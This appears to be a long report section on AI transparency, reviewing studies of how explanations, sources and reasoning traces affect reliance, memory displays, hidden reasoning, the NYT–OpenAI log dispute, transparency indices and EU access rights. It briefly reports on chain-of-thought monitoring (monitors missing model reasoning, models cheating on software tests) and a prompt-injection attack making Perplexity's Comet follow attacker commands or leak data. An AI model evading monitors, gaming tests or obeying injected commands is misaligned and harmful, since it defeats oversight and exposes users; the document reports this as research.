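Some of the best evidence predates ChatGPT. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a model. The model was a formula that added up amounts for features such as floor area. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the price it produced. The formula used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

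People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but that difference didn't reappear in the second.

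To see whether people would catch a large error, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that all the numbers had distracted participants from the odd layout. When they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected errors better in an experiment where everyone wrote down an estimate before seeing the model.

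*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Also highlighting the words behind the recommendation did not raise accuracy further, and people who saw these explanations were right 88 percent of the time.

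The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on this task, so they learned to rely on it less.

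### When the explanation is fluent prose

Language models can write a persuasive explanation for almost any answer, even a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and an invented assistant's answers to them. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The first two columns of figures show how often people gave the same answer as the assistant. The other columns show the results of the formula above, first for the experiment's own mix of answers and then for an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time.

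| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions if half the advice is right | Correct decisions if 80% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, as in the older studies. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. (People accepted so many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong without help.)

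The last column assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates from a more reliable assistant, which they might not. When half the advice was wrong, people made the most correct decisions with sources alone. Under that assumption, adding the explanation would lead to more correct decisions overall if the assistant were usually right, so a company could honestly conclude that explanations work. But people would also accept more of the assistant's mistakes, so which display is better depends on how much harm those mistakes do.

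Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People who do click can find a conflict between the source and the answer, which 45 participants gave as a reason for disagreeing with the assistant. For people who don't click, the links may only make an answer look better. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users check chatbots, cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. It also notes that the wording of uncertainty can change how much people rely on a model.

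Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with a self-contradictory explanation and 83.3 percent of those with a consistent one. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

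The evidence on reasoning traces is more mixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different display.

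| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw a reasoning trace accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that traces made people accept answers regardless of whether they were correct. Only the explanation that defended the answer made people accept more of both right and wrong answers, consistent with the older finding.

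According to the abstract, the arguments for and against were also the only display that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw traces did so equally well. People who saw the two-sided display accepted the smallest share of wrong answers. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points, roughly the size of the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent. A larger study would be needed to confirm that the drop wasn't due to chance.

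People's ratings of the displays were a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. They rated the explanation defending the answer as helpful 83 percent of the time, more than any other display, although it also led them to accept the largest number of wrong answers. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly.

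Trust can also fall without any clear change in decisions. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants reported trusting the language model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but the study found no significant difference in how much they relied on it. Several made few edits to the model's text because they were short of time.

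### What people believe about an assistant's memory

These experiments put the display in front of people and asked for a judgement. Users of a chat assistant first have to know that there is something to look at. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding stored text and adding it to the prompt.)

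Some participants thought memory lasted only for a single conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group described a system that summarises conversations and stores selected points, the closest of the three to how ChatGPT's memory works. Many admitted they didn't know, and one AI researcher had never used the feature.

Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation may start a new chat to get rid of a mistake, but in the ADHD case, the new chat is where the false entry causes harm. The belief about training is partly right, since Google trains on Gemini prompts and responses. But a person who confuses training with stored memory may expect deleting an entry to also remove the information from the model, or may not bother to delete it because they assume the model already contains it.

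One participant, who had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it, complained that ChatGPT announces updated memories but "won't tell you which memory was used". Another said that showing this was necessary to make the system less of a black box. Others wanted to approve changes before a new memory replaced an old one. Participants mentioned using ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, so they were describing an older design, and ChatGPT's Sources list now provides part of what they wanted. Eighteen interviews are also too few to show how common each belief is. But in the 40 interviews for *Ghost of the past* (2024), most participants didn't know that assistants had a memory system.

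There seem to be no public figures on how many people open their memory settings. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that only 4.64 percent of 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory followed a direct command from the user, close to the share in the eighty donated accounts. This is an indirect clue, because people have little reason to look for entries they never asked for.

Few experiments have varied whether people can see an AI system's memory. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos in which adding a hidden memory lowered people's opinion of a chatbot, while adding a visible one improved it. The study measured opinions, which may be a poor guide to decisions, as the refund example shows. A better test would be to plant false entries in people's memory stores and count how many they find and correct, with and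 without a display.

In Yang (2025), *The Impact of Memorization Capability on User’s Privacy Disclosure Behavior*, 84 people used a health chatbot with or without memory. Those whose chatbot had memory were less willing to disclose private information, mainly because they saw more risk. A display that makes people aware of the memory for the first time might have the same effect. If the risk is real, people would be judging the assistant better, but they could also withhold details it needs to give good health advice.

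### When looking helps

People check more effectively when something gives them a reason to doubt. The note about the unusual apartment and the contradictory figures for Brazil both did this. A memory page in the settings doesn't do this for the parent, because nothing connects it to the odd productivity advice. A line under the advice, such as "based on: has difficulty concentrating", would give the parent a reason to doubt the advice while reading it.

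The parent could also settle the doubt immediately. Most of the exam participants couldn't tell whether a physics answer was right, however much reasoning they saw. Those who said they already knew the answer judged 80 percent of cases correctly with no explanation, against 47 percent for those who said they couldn't solve the problem, although the first group was small. Users reading a memory entry about themselves nearly always know the answer already. The parent knows whether they have attention problems and needs no training to spot the mistake. This knowledge doesn't help users spot a cause that a reasoning trace leaves out.

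Trained reviewers can verify things that lay users can't. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), biologists supervised an AI agent that analysed images of tissue. They said its plain-language explanations increased their trust, but they still wanted to see images or plots. In one session, the agent chose an unsuitable method for outlining cells, so the cells came out large. A biologist who knows the tissue can notice that error in a picture, but a lay user might read the explanation and miss it.

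But expertise doesn't guarantee careful checking. In the 18 occasions the study recorded involving checks by an AI reviewer, the biologists glanced at the results 13 times, inspected them closely four times and once didn't look at all. Eight participants also had trouble following what the agent was doing as it worked. Experience in the field may not help with an unfamiliar kind of failure either. OpenAI's leaders, for example, missed the significance of the agents' message board.

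Checking also takes time, and it catches fewer mistakes as a system improves. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always finds the mistake if there is one. Finding each mistake then takes ten minutes on average if one answer in five is wrong, and 100 minutes if one in fifty is. People who stop checking a fairly reliable assistant may therefore be making a sensible choice, unless the rare mistake would do serious harm. Asking them to check everything doesn't solve this. In *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy controls for agents that browse the web, users valued seeing and controlling what the agent did, but found constant decisions a burden. They also distinguished clearly between high-stakes and low-stakes data, so a designer could interrupt them only when the data is high-stakes.

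Showing an AI agent's work in small steps can make it easier to check. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent whose users can inspect, question and redirect each step as it happens. According to the paper, this helped participants verify the work, and several found it more valuable when later steps depended on earlier ones. A user who corrects an early mistake, such as a wrong column, doesn't have to trace it back from a wrong total many steps later.

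Finally, people need to be able to act on what they find. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) compared versions of a robot coach. People gave an average trust rating of 4.46 to a version with control but little information, and 4.10 to one with plenty of information but no control. A version with both scored 4.81, though it also behaved more proactively. These trust ratings reflect what people value, but they don't measure whether people caught more mistakes.

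Control is worth less when people can't tell whether it works. Participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) generally understood what a delete button was supposed to do, but some doubted that the company would delete the data, and they had no way to check. Their doubt was reasonable, since the audit of five assistants found that ChatGPT and Copilot still revealed a lot after deletion.

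Xu and colleagues try to reduce the need for inspection. They collected 179 cases from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted the information into 15 categories. Their prototype lets users choose categories in advance and keeps conversations in those categories out of memory, though the assistant can still use the information within the conversation. Fifteen people tried both this and the usual method of deleting entries afterwards. They described the advance rules as more usable and trustworthy, and said they better understood what the system would remember.

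An advance rule would protect the parent only if the system recognised the question about ADHD symptoms as a health question, and Claude's default against saving health information has the same limitation. The participants' trust in the prototype doesn't show how often its filter would miss such a conversation, so a user would still need a complete memory page to find out.

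## Why do companies show less than they record?

Providers already hold much of what a complete memory page would show. In the audit of five assistants, ChatGPT could produce 67 of 83 personal details, while its memory page displayed 33. Technical limits explain some of the gap between what companies record and what they show, and the rest comes from choices that a company could reverse, though it may have good reasons not to.

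### Reasoning that a rival could copy

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Users saw a model-written summary of the reasoning trace, but not the trace itself. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the company wants to check traces for problems such as manipulation of the user, and believes this will work only if it doesn't train the model to make its traces polite or compliant. Without that training, traces may contain text that OpenAI doesn't want customers to see, so it hides them. The company also cites user experience and competitive advantage.

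The post doesn't explain the competitive advantage, but traces are valuable training material. A rival can send a model thousands of hard problems, save the replies and train its own model to imitate them, which developers call distillation. If the replies include traces as well as answers, the rival's model also learns how to reach those answers, including how to notice a mistake and start again. The provider can ban distillation in its terms and block accounts that send suspiciously many questions, but it can't stop anyone from training on replies they have already saved.

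It is hard to know how common this is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only seven of thirteen developers disclosed which other models their flagship model was derived from.

OpenAI charges developers who build on o1 for reasoning tokens, even though it hides them. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating to be billed for tokens he couldn't read. OpenAI concedes that hiding traces has disadvantages, and says it tries to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. "This user has trouble focusing" probably wouldn't count as a useful idea, although the parent in the ADHD case needs to see that line most.

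OpenAI's monitoring argument is a good reason not to train traces to look presentable. It justifies hiding them from users only if the company would otherwise feel pressure to tidy them up, and it does not justify hiding them from an auditor, who can cope with unpleasant text. Hiding the traces also did not fully protect them from the effects of training, since OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded some of them.

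Two years later, the main providers differed in how much reasoning they showed developers, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use. OpenAI still provided only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic let developers choose between the raw reasoning trace, a summary and no readable text. Google's cloud platform, Vertex, showed raw reasoning only in its own console and used cryptographic signatures to protect the reasoning between turns of a conversation. Consumer apps may show less than these developer options. Developers also cannot confirm that a trace labelled "raw" is exactly what a closed model wrote.

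Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read its whole reasoning trace. Rivals can therefore copy the trace freely, but a company that builds a product on the model can still hide the trace from its customers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined thirty widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten displayed detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning, and six displayed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use.

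### What a summary loses

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much providers' summaries leave out. In the experiment with exam answers, people who saw a summary judged slightly fewer answers correctly than people who saw the whole trace, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

If a trace mentions an influence on the answer with probability f, and the summary keeps the mention with probability s, the user sees it with probability f × s. For the hint about a previous conversation, f was 35.5 percent. If a summary kept half of such mentions, the user would see one in about 18 percent of the cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the ADHD entry influenced an answer. Reading a full trace that doesn't mention the entry lowers that estimate to about 39 percent, but reading a summary that doesn't mention it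 would lower it only to about 45 percent.

Critics of hidden reasoning may also expect too much from the raw text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish whether a trace is accessible from whether a monitor can detect a given behaviour. In their study of how models reason about security flaws, internal measurements gave evidence of what the models represented and how this affected their output. Yet a monitor given the correct answer for comparison did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The test used only open-weight models, and monitors do much better at catching other behaviour, such as cheating on software tests.

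A provider could let outsiders check traces later without publishing them. It could send each answer with a cryptographic commitment to the hidden trace. A rival could learn nothing about the trace from the commitment. If the parent complained, a court could order the provider to produce the trace, then check it against the commitment.

### Logs that users wanted deleted

A log complete enough to settle a complaint also contains whatever people told the assistant, including details about relatives and colleagues who never used it, so privacy is a serious reason to keep less and show less. In a copyright case against OpenAI, privacy conflicted directly with accountability.

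The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without paying. ChatGPT's past output could be evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of it. The issue first came before the court in January 2025, and on 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and to store them separately (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). OpenAI called the order an "overreach" that put its users' privacy at risk, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

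Wang declined to reconsider, and on 26 June Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining logs would contain too few of the chats at issue. But the order also covered people who deleted chats for other reasons.

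Suppose the parent had deleted the question about their child's symptoms that June. It would have disappeared from their chat history, but OpenAI would have kept a copy because of a lawsuit about newspaper articles. The child would have had no say in either decision. Yet if the parent had later complained about the productivity advice, that copy would have been the best evidence that the assistant had confused the parent with the child.

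OpenAI had to preserve new logs for about four and a half months. The newspapers and OpenAI agreed to end this duty as of 26 September in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside.

The parties then disputed what OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI offered to search its logs itself and produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs. That would have exposed fewer strangers' chats, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's search. Wang instead ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs, and Stein agreed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He accepted that users were protected by the limit on the number of logs,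 the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she postponed deciding whether to penalise the company.

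The law firm commentary *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Duane Morris, 2025) describes an opportunity for companies to propose narrower terms that protect privacy. Sampling chats and removing names both help, but a chat that describes someone's town, job and rare illness may still identify them. Sampling also suits only some disputes. A large sample can show how often ChatGPT repeats articles, but it would include the parent's conversation only by chance. For individual complaints, a provider could offer people a downloadable copy of a chat when they delete it, and commit to proving that the copy is genuine.

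Companies could at least explain what deletion does. Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, didn't say in their privacy policies whether or how a deletion request removes a user's data from the training material.

### Scattered sources and scattered records

Some information is hard to display because no single record contains it. When a background process such as ChatGPT's dreaming rewrites a whole profile from past chats, a sentence in the profile may have no single source. If the process reads 200 chats at once, a list of everything it used would have 200 items, too many to be useful. Asking the model for its sources would produce a shorter list, but models' accounts of what they relied on are often wrong. Testing the effect of each chat would require rerunning the process without that chat, for a total of 200 extra runs. The problem is technical,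 but it results from a design the company chose. If the process handled a few chats at a time and recorded which ones it used for each update, each sentence would have fewer possible sources to check.

A complete record may also be split among several companies. The shop's log in the refund case contained everything, but a shop that builds its agent with HubSpot's Breeze depends on HubSpot for the platform and OpenAI for the model, and it might use a third company's memory software. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every use of its agents and that the shop can't inspect how the model behaves.

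Gaps add up quickly. If four companies each still have their part of the record with 90 percent probability, independently of one another, the chance that the whole record survives is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

Even if every part survives, somebody has to match them up. This is partly a technical problem, but the companies can solve most of it by agreeing in their contracts to put the same reference number on every record of a request and to hand over their part after a complaint. When an agent visits a website not covered by such a contract, the website's log can help only if the agent identifies itself. Of the thirty agents, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a site could verify where they came from. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

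### Answers that nobody can reproduce

A company can also truthfully say that it can't reproduce the answer a user complains about. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that AI output can vary with context, wording and earlier interactions, which makes problems harder to reproduce and analyse.

Part of the difficulty comes from the random choice of words. Recording the random numbers helps, but may not be enough. A provider's computers process many requests together and may add up the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer may follow from that word. Suppose a rerun has a 99 percent chance of matching the original at each token. A 300-token answer then comes out identical with probability

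0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An investigator often doesn't need to reproduce the original answer exactly. To compare answers with and without the ADHD entry, they need the same model and the full context, but not the same random choices.

The provider decides whether to keep the same model available. It can update a model without telling users, or serve a version with less precise weights to save money. All thirteen companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index publish a change log, but six don't explain how they number and retire versions. Amazon disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024, it described version numbers for its Titan models and promised customers notice of new versions and time to switch. In 2025, it said it didn't publish its versioning rules for the newer Nova family, though its cloud service labels each model with its life-cycle stage.

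When a provider retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer rerun it. The provider could keep the weights and make them available to investigators for as long as people can still bring complaints. Storing the weights costs far less than keeping the model in service for everyone.

### Security, trade secrets and liability

A complete memory page would be useful to anyone who broke into the account. In the audit, no page showed a passport or social security number. Leaving these out gives some protection against a thief, but it also leaves the user unaware that the assistant has the number. A page could instead list "passport number, saved 3 March" and hide the digits. Agents add another risk, because attackers can hide commands in web pages. According to Staufer and colleagues, researchers showed in 2025 that such attacks could make Perplexity's Comet browser carry out an attacker's commands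 or reveal data from connected services.

Companies also cite security when they refuse to describe how they build models. Google told Wan and colleagues that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. It also warned that describing training data could help someone plant harmful material in it. Anthropic gave a more general explanation under 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects competitive advantages and intellectual property.

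Wan and colleagues reply that useful disclosure needn't reveal much. Eight of the thirteen companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their model weights from theft, even though one would expect security to justify keeping this private.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that companies became secretive about training data to gain an advantage over competitors and avoid liability. They reviewed five published summaries of training data, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four a passing grade. As of March 2026, they had found no summary from the leading developers. They argue that wealthy companies can write these summaries if small teams can.

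IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on how it built its model, including the cost, which it put at about $10 million for a model with eight billion parameters. This is a good answer to the claim that disclosure is too much work, but not to the claim that it would hurt a company's business. A company whose main asset is a frontier model has more to lose by publishing its methods than IBM does. It may also be in court over its training data, and Wan and colleagues note that reporting a model's risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

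None of this explains much about the ADHD entry. A sentence about the parent isn't a trade secret, and showing it to them wouldn't help a competitor learn how OpenAI trains models. The method for selecting entries may be worth protecting, since an attacker who knew it could write text designed to be saved to memory, but a provider can keep the method confidential and still display the entries.

### Storage and attention

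Storage costs depend on what a company keeps. Suppose a model reads 50,000 tokens of context for one answer. That is about 200 kilobytes of text, so a million such answers a day would take up 200 gigabytes, which a large provider can easily afford. Now suppose the provider also saves the activations, with 80 layers, 8,000 numbers per layer for every token and two bytes per number:

50,000 × 80 × 8,000 × 2 bytes = 64 gigabytes

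That is for a single answer, so providers are unlikely to store the activations routinely. They don't need to, because an investigator with the text and the weights can recalculate them. Keeping the full context and the model is therefore much more important than keeping measurements of the model's internals.

People have limited attention for records. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't read 70,000 messages themselves, and most people who received clickable sources in an experiment never opened one. Designers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep a page short and leave some entries out of a summary. But a short page can link to a longer one, so limited attention doesn't explain why users can't look up the missing entries anywhere.

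### Two attempts to measure disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on whether they disclose specific information about how they build, release and monitor their models. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point. For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

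| Developer | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |
| xAI | 14 | New |

(In places, the paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the figures in the table fit its overall average of 40.69.)

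The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The recent fall overstates how much individual companies changed. Based on the changes in the table, the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 dropped by an average of only 5 or 6 points. Much of the remaining fall came from a different selection of companies, including four low-scoring newcomers. The researchers also made the test harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged.

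Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the research team's own summary, reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before.

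The parent can learn little from a high score. One indicator covers whether users can see the text a model generates on the way to its answer, and another covers the policy for keeping and deleting data. None covers whether users can see what an assistant has stored about them or which memories it retrieved. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it. That is a fair way to score honesty, but the information may still be unavailable.

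The AI Agent Index covers products instead of the models behind them. It has 45 fields for each of the thirty agents, on subjects such as memory, monitoring and safety tests. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56 percent. The share was 66 percent for business agents, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat-based agents. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. The 2024 edition used different criteria and covered different products, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure is getting better or worse.

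An empty field means only that the researchers found nothing public, and the company may still have a safeguard. They sent every company its entries and allowed four weeks for corrections, but companies commented substantively on only four of the thirty agents' entries. A filled field doesn't prove that a company has a safeguard either, because the researchers recorded what companies had published and didn't test the agents. A company that described its memory page as complete would have a filled field, even if an audit with invented users found that the page left out half of the information the assistant had about them.

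## What must companies record, and who may inspect it?

A company's description of its memory page is weak evidence unless someone can check it against the underlying records. The law offers four ways to do that. Under a right of access, people can get the data an organisation holds about them, and under a right to an explanation, they can learn how it reached a decision. A logging duty requires companies to keep records before anyone complains. Inspection allows an authority or an auditor to examine the records, and sometimes the system.

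The European Union has rules of all four kinds:

| Instrument | Who can use it | Against whom | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: GDPR Article 15 | Anyone whose data an organisation processes | The controller | A copy of the data |
| Explanation: GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to significant, solely automated decisions | The controller | How the system used their data to reach the result |
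| Explanation: AI Act Article 86 | People harmed by certain decisions based on high-risk AI | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Logs: AI Act Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Authorities | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Automatic records, which companies must keep for at least six months |
| Inspection: GDPR Article 58; AI Act Articles 91 and 92 | Data protection authorities; the European Commission | Controllers and processors; providers of general-purpose models | Personal data, documents and, in some cases, access to the model |

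The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data. For a private ChatGPT or Gemini account, this is the provider. If the parent in the ADHD case used an assistant through work, the controller would usually be the employer.

### Asking for a copy

Suppose the parent lives in Germany and has a private account. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, they can ask the provider for a copy of their personal data without giving a reason, and the provider normally has a month to reply. The eighty people who donated their ChatGPT data to researchers used this right to get it.

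The right of access covers more than what the memory page shows. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit check, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a customer could demand the profile a company had generated about her. By the same reasoning, an assistant's inferences about a user are the user's personal data. A complete reply to an access request would therefore include an inference such as "has difficulty concentrating", even if the memory summary left it out.

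The parent can then ask the provider to correct or erase the statement. Article 16 requires the provider to correct inaccurate data without undue delay. Article 17 requires it to erase data in certain cases, for example if it no longer needs the data or never had a lawful basis for processing it. Correction is the simpler claim because it depends only on the statement being false. The parent may also have a right to erasure, since a statement about attention problems is arguably health data, which companies may process only on narrower grounds.

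These rights cover the false memory more directly than any other instrument, because they apply even if the provider never uses the entry for an important decision. But the parent can't tell whether the copy is complete. A provider might send the chats and the saved memories but not the profile that a background process has written. The parent can complain to a data protection authority, which can demand all the personal data the provider holds. The authority could then compare what is stored with the memory page, whereas the researchers who audited five assistants had to infer what was stored from the assistants' answers. The authority should also test any correction, since some assistants still revealed details after their users had deleted them.

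Even a complete copy may not show whether the system retrieved the entry for the productivity advice. Log entries about the parent are personal data too, so the parent could ask for them. But Article 15 doesn't require a company to keep a log in case somebody asks, and the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. If the provider deletes its retrieval records after a week, the parent can still get the entry corrected but can't prove that it shaped the advice.

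### What counts as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. When CK asked about the assessment, the company sent her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic details equally. According to the Austrian court, that score showed very good credit. Users of an AI assistant have the same problem when their memory page looks harmless but the assistant draws on something else.

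Another Austrian court had already ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain how it scored CK. The company gave her no further information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went back to court. An expert listed what she would need: the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

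The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the ruling, people must be able to tell which of their data the company used and how it used them. The Court suggested that a company could do this by telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

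For a system with stored memory, this means comparing results with and without a particular entry. Suppose a bank's assistant refuses a loan in 70 of 100 runs with the entry and 15 of 100 without it. The bank could give the applicant those two figures without revealing how the model works. But the right to an explanation is of little use if the bank hasn't kept the original context and the model.

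Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep its general rule denying access wherever disclosure would expose a trade secret. A company that treats its method for selecting memories as a trade secret might therefore still have to show it to a judge.

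The parent probably can't use any of this. The ruling concerns Article 22 decisions, such as refusing credit, that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The parent is free to ignore productivity advice. Article 15 requires explanations "at least in those cases", so a lawyer could argue for a wider duty, but the Court didn't rule that one exists.

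The same false entry could have more serious effects at work. Suppose the parent's employer uses an assistant to rank staff for promotion, and the entry moves the parent from second place to ninth. If the employer promotes the top three automatically, the parent has a good claim to an explanation. If a manager makes the final choice, the claim depends on how closely she follows the ranking. Under the earlier SCHUFA ruling, a credit score can itself be a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox. A court might treat the ranking the same way.

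### Rights and logs from December 2027

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the official text as of July 2026, people can ask a deployer to explain an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

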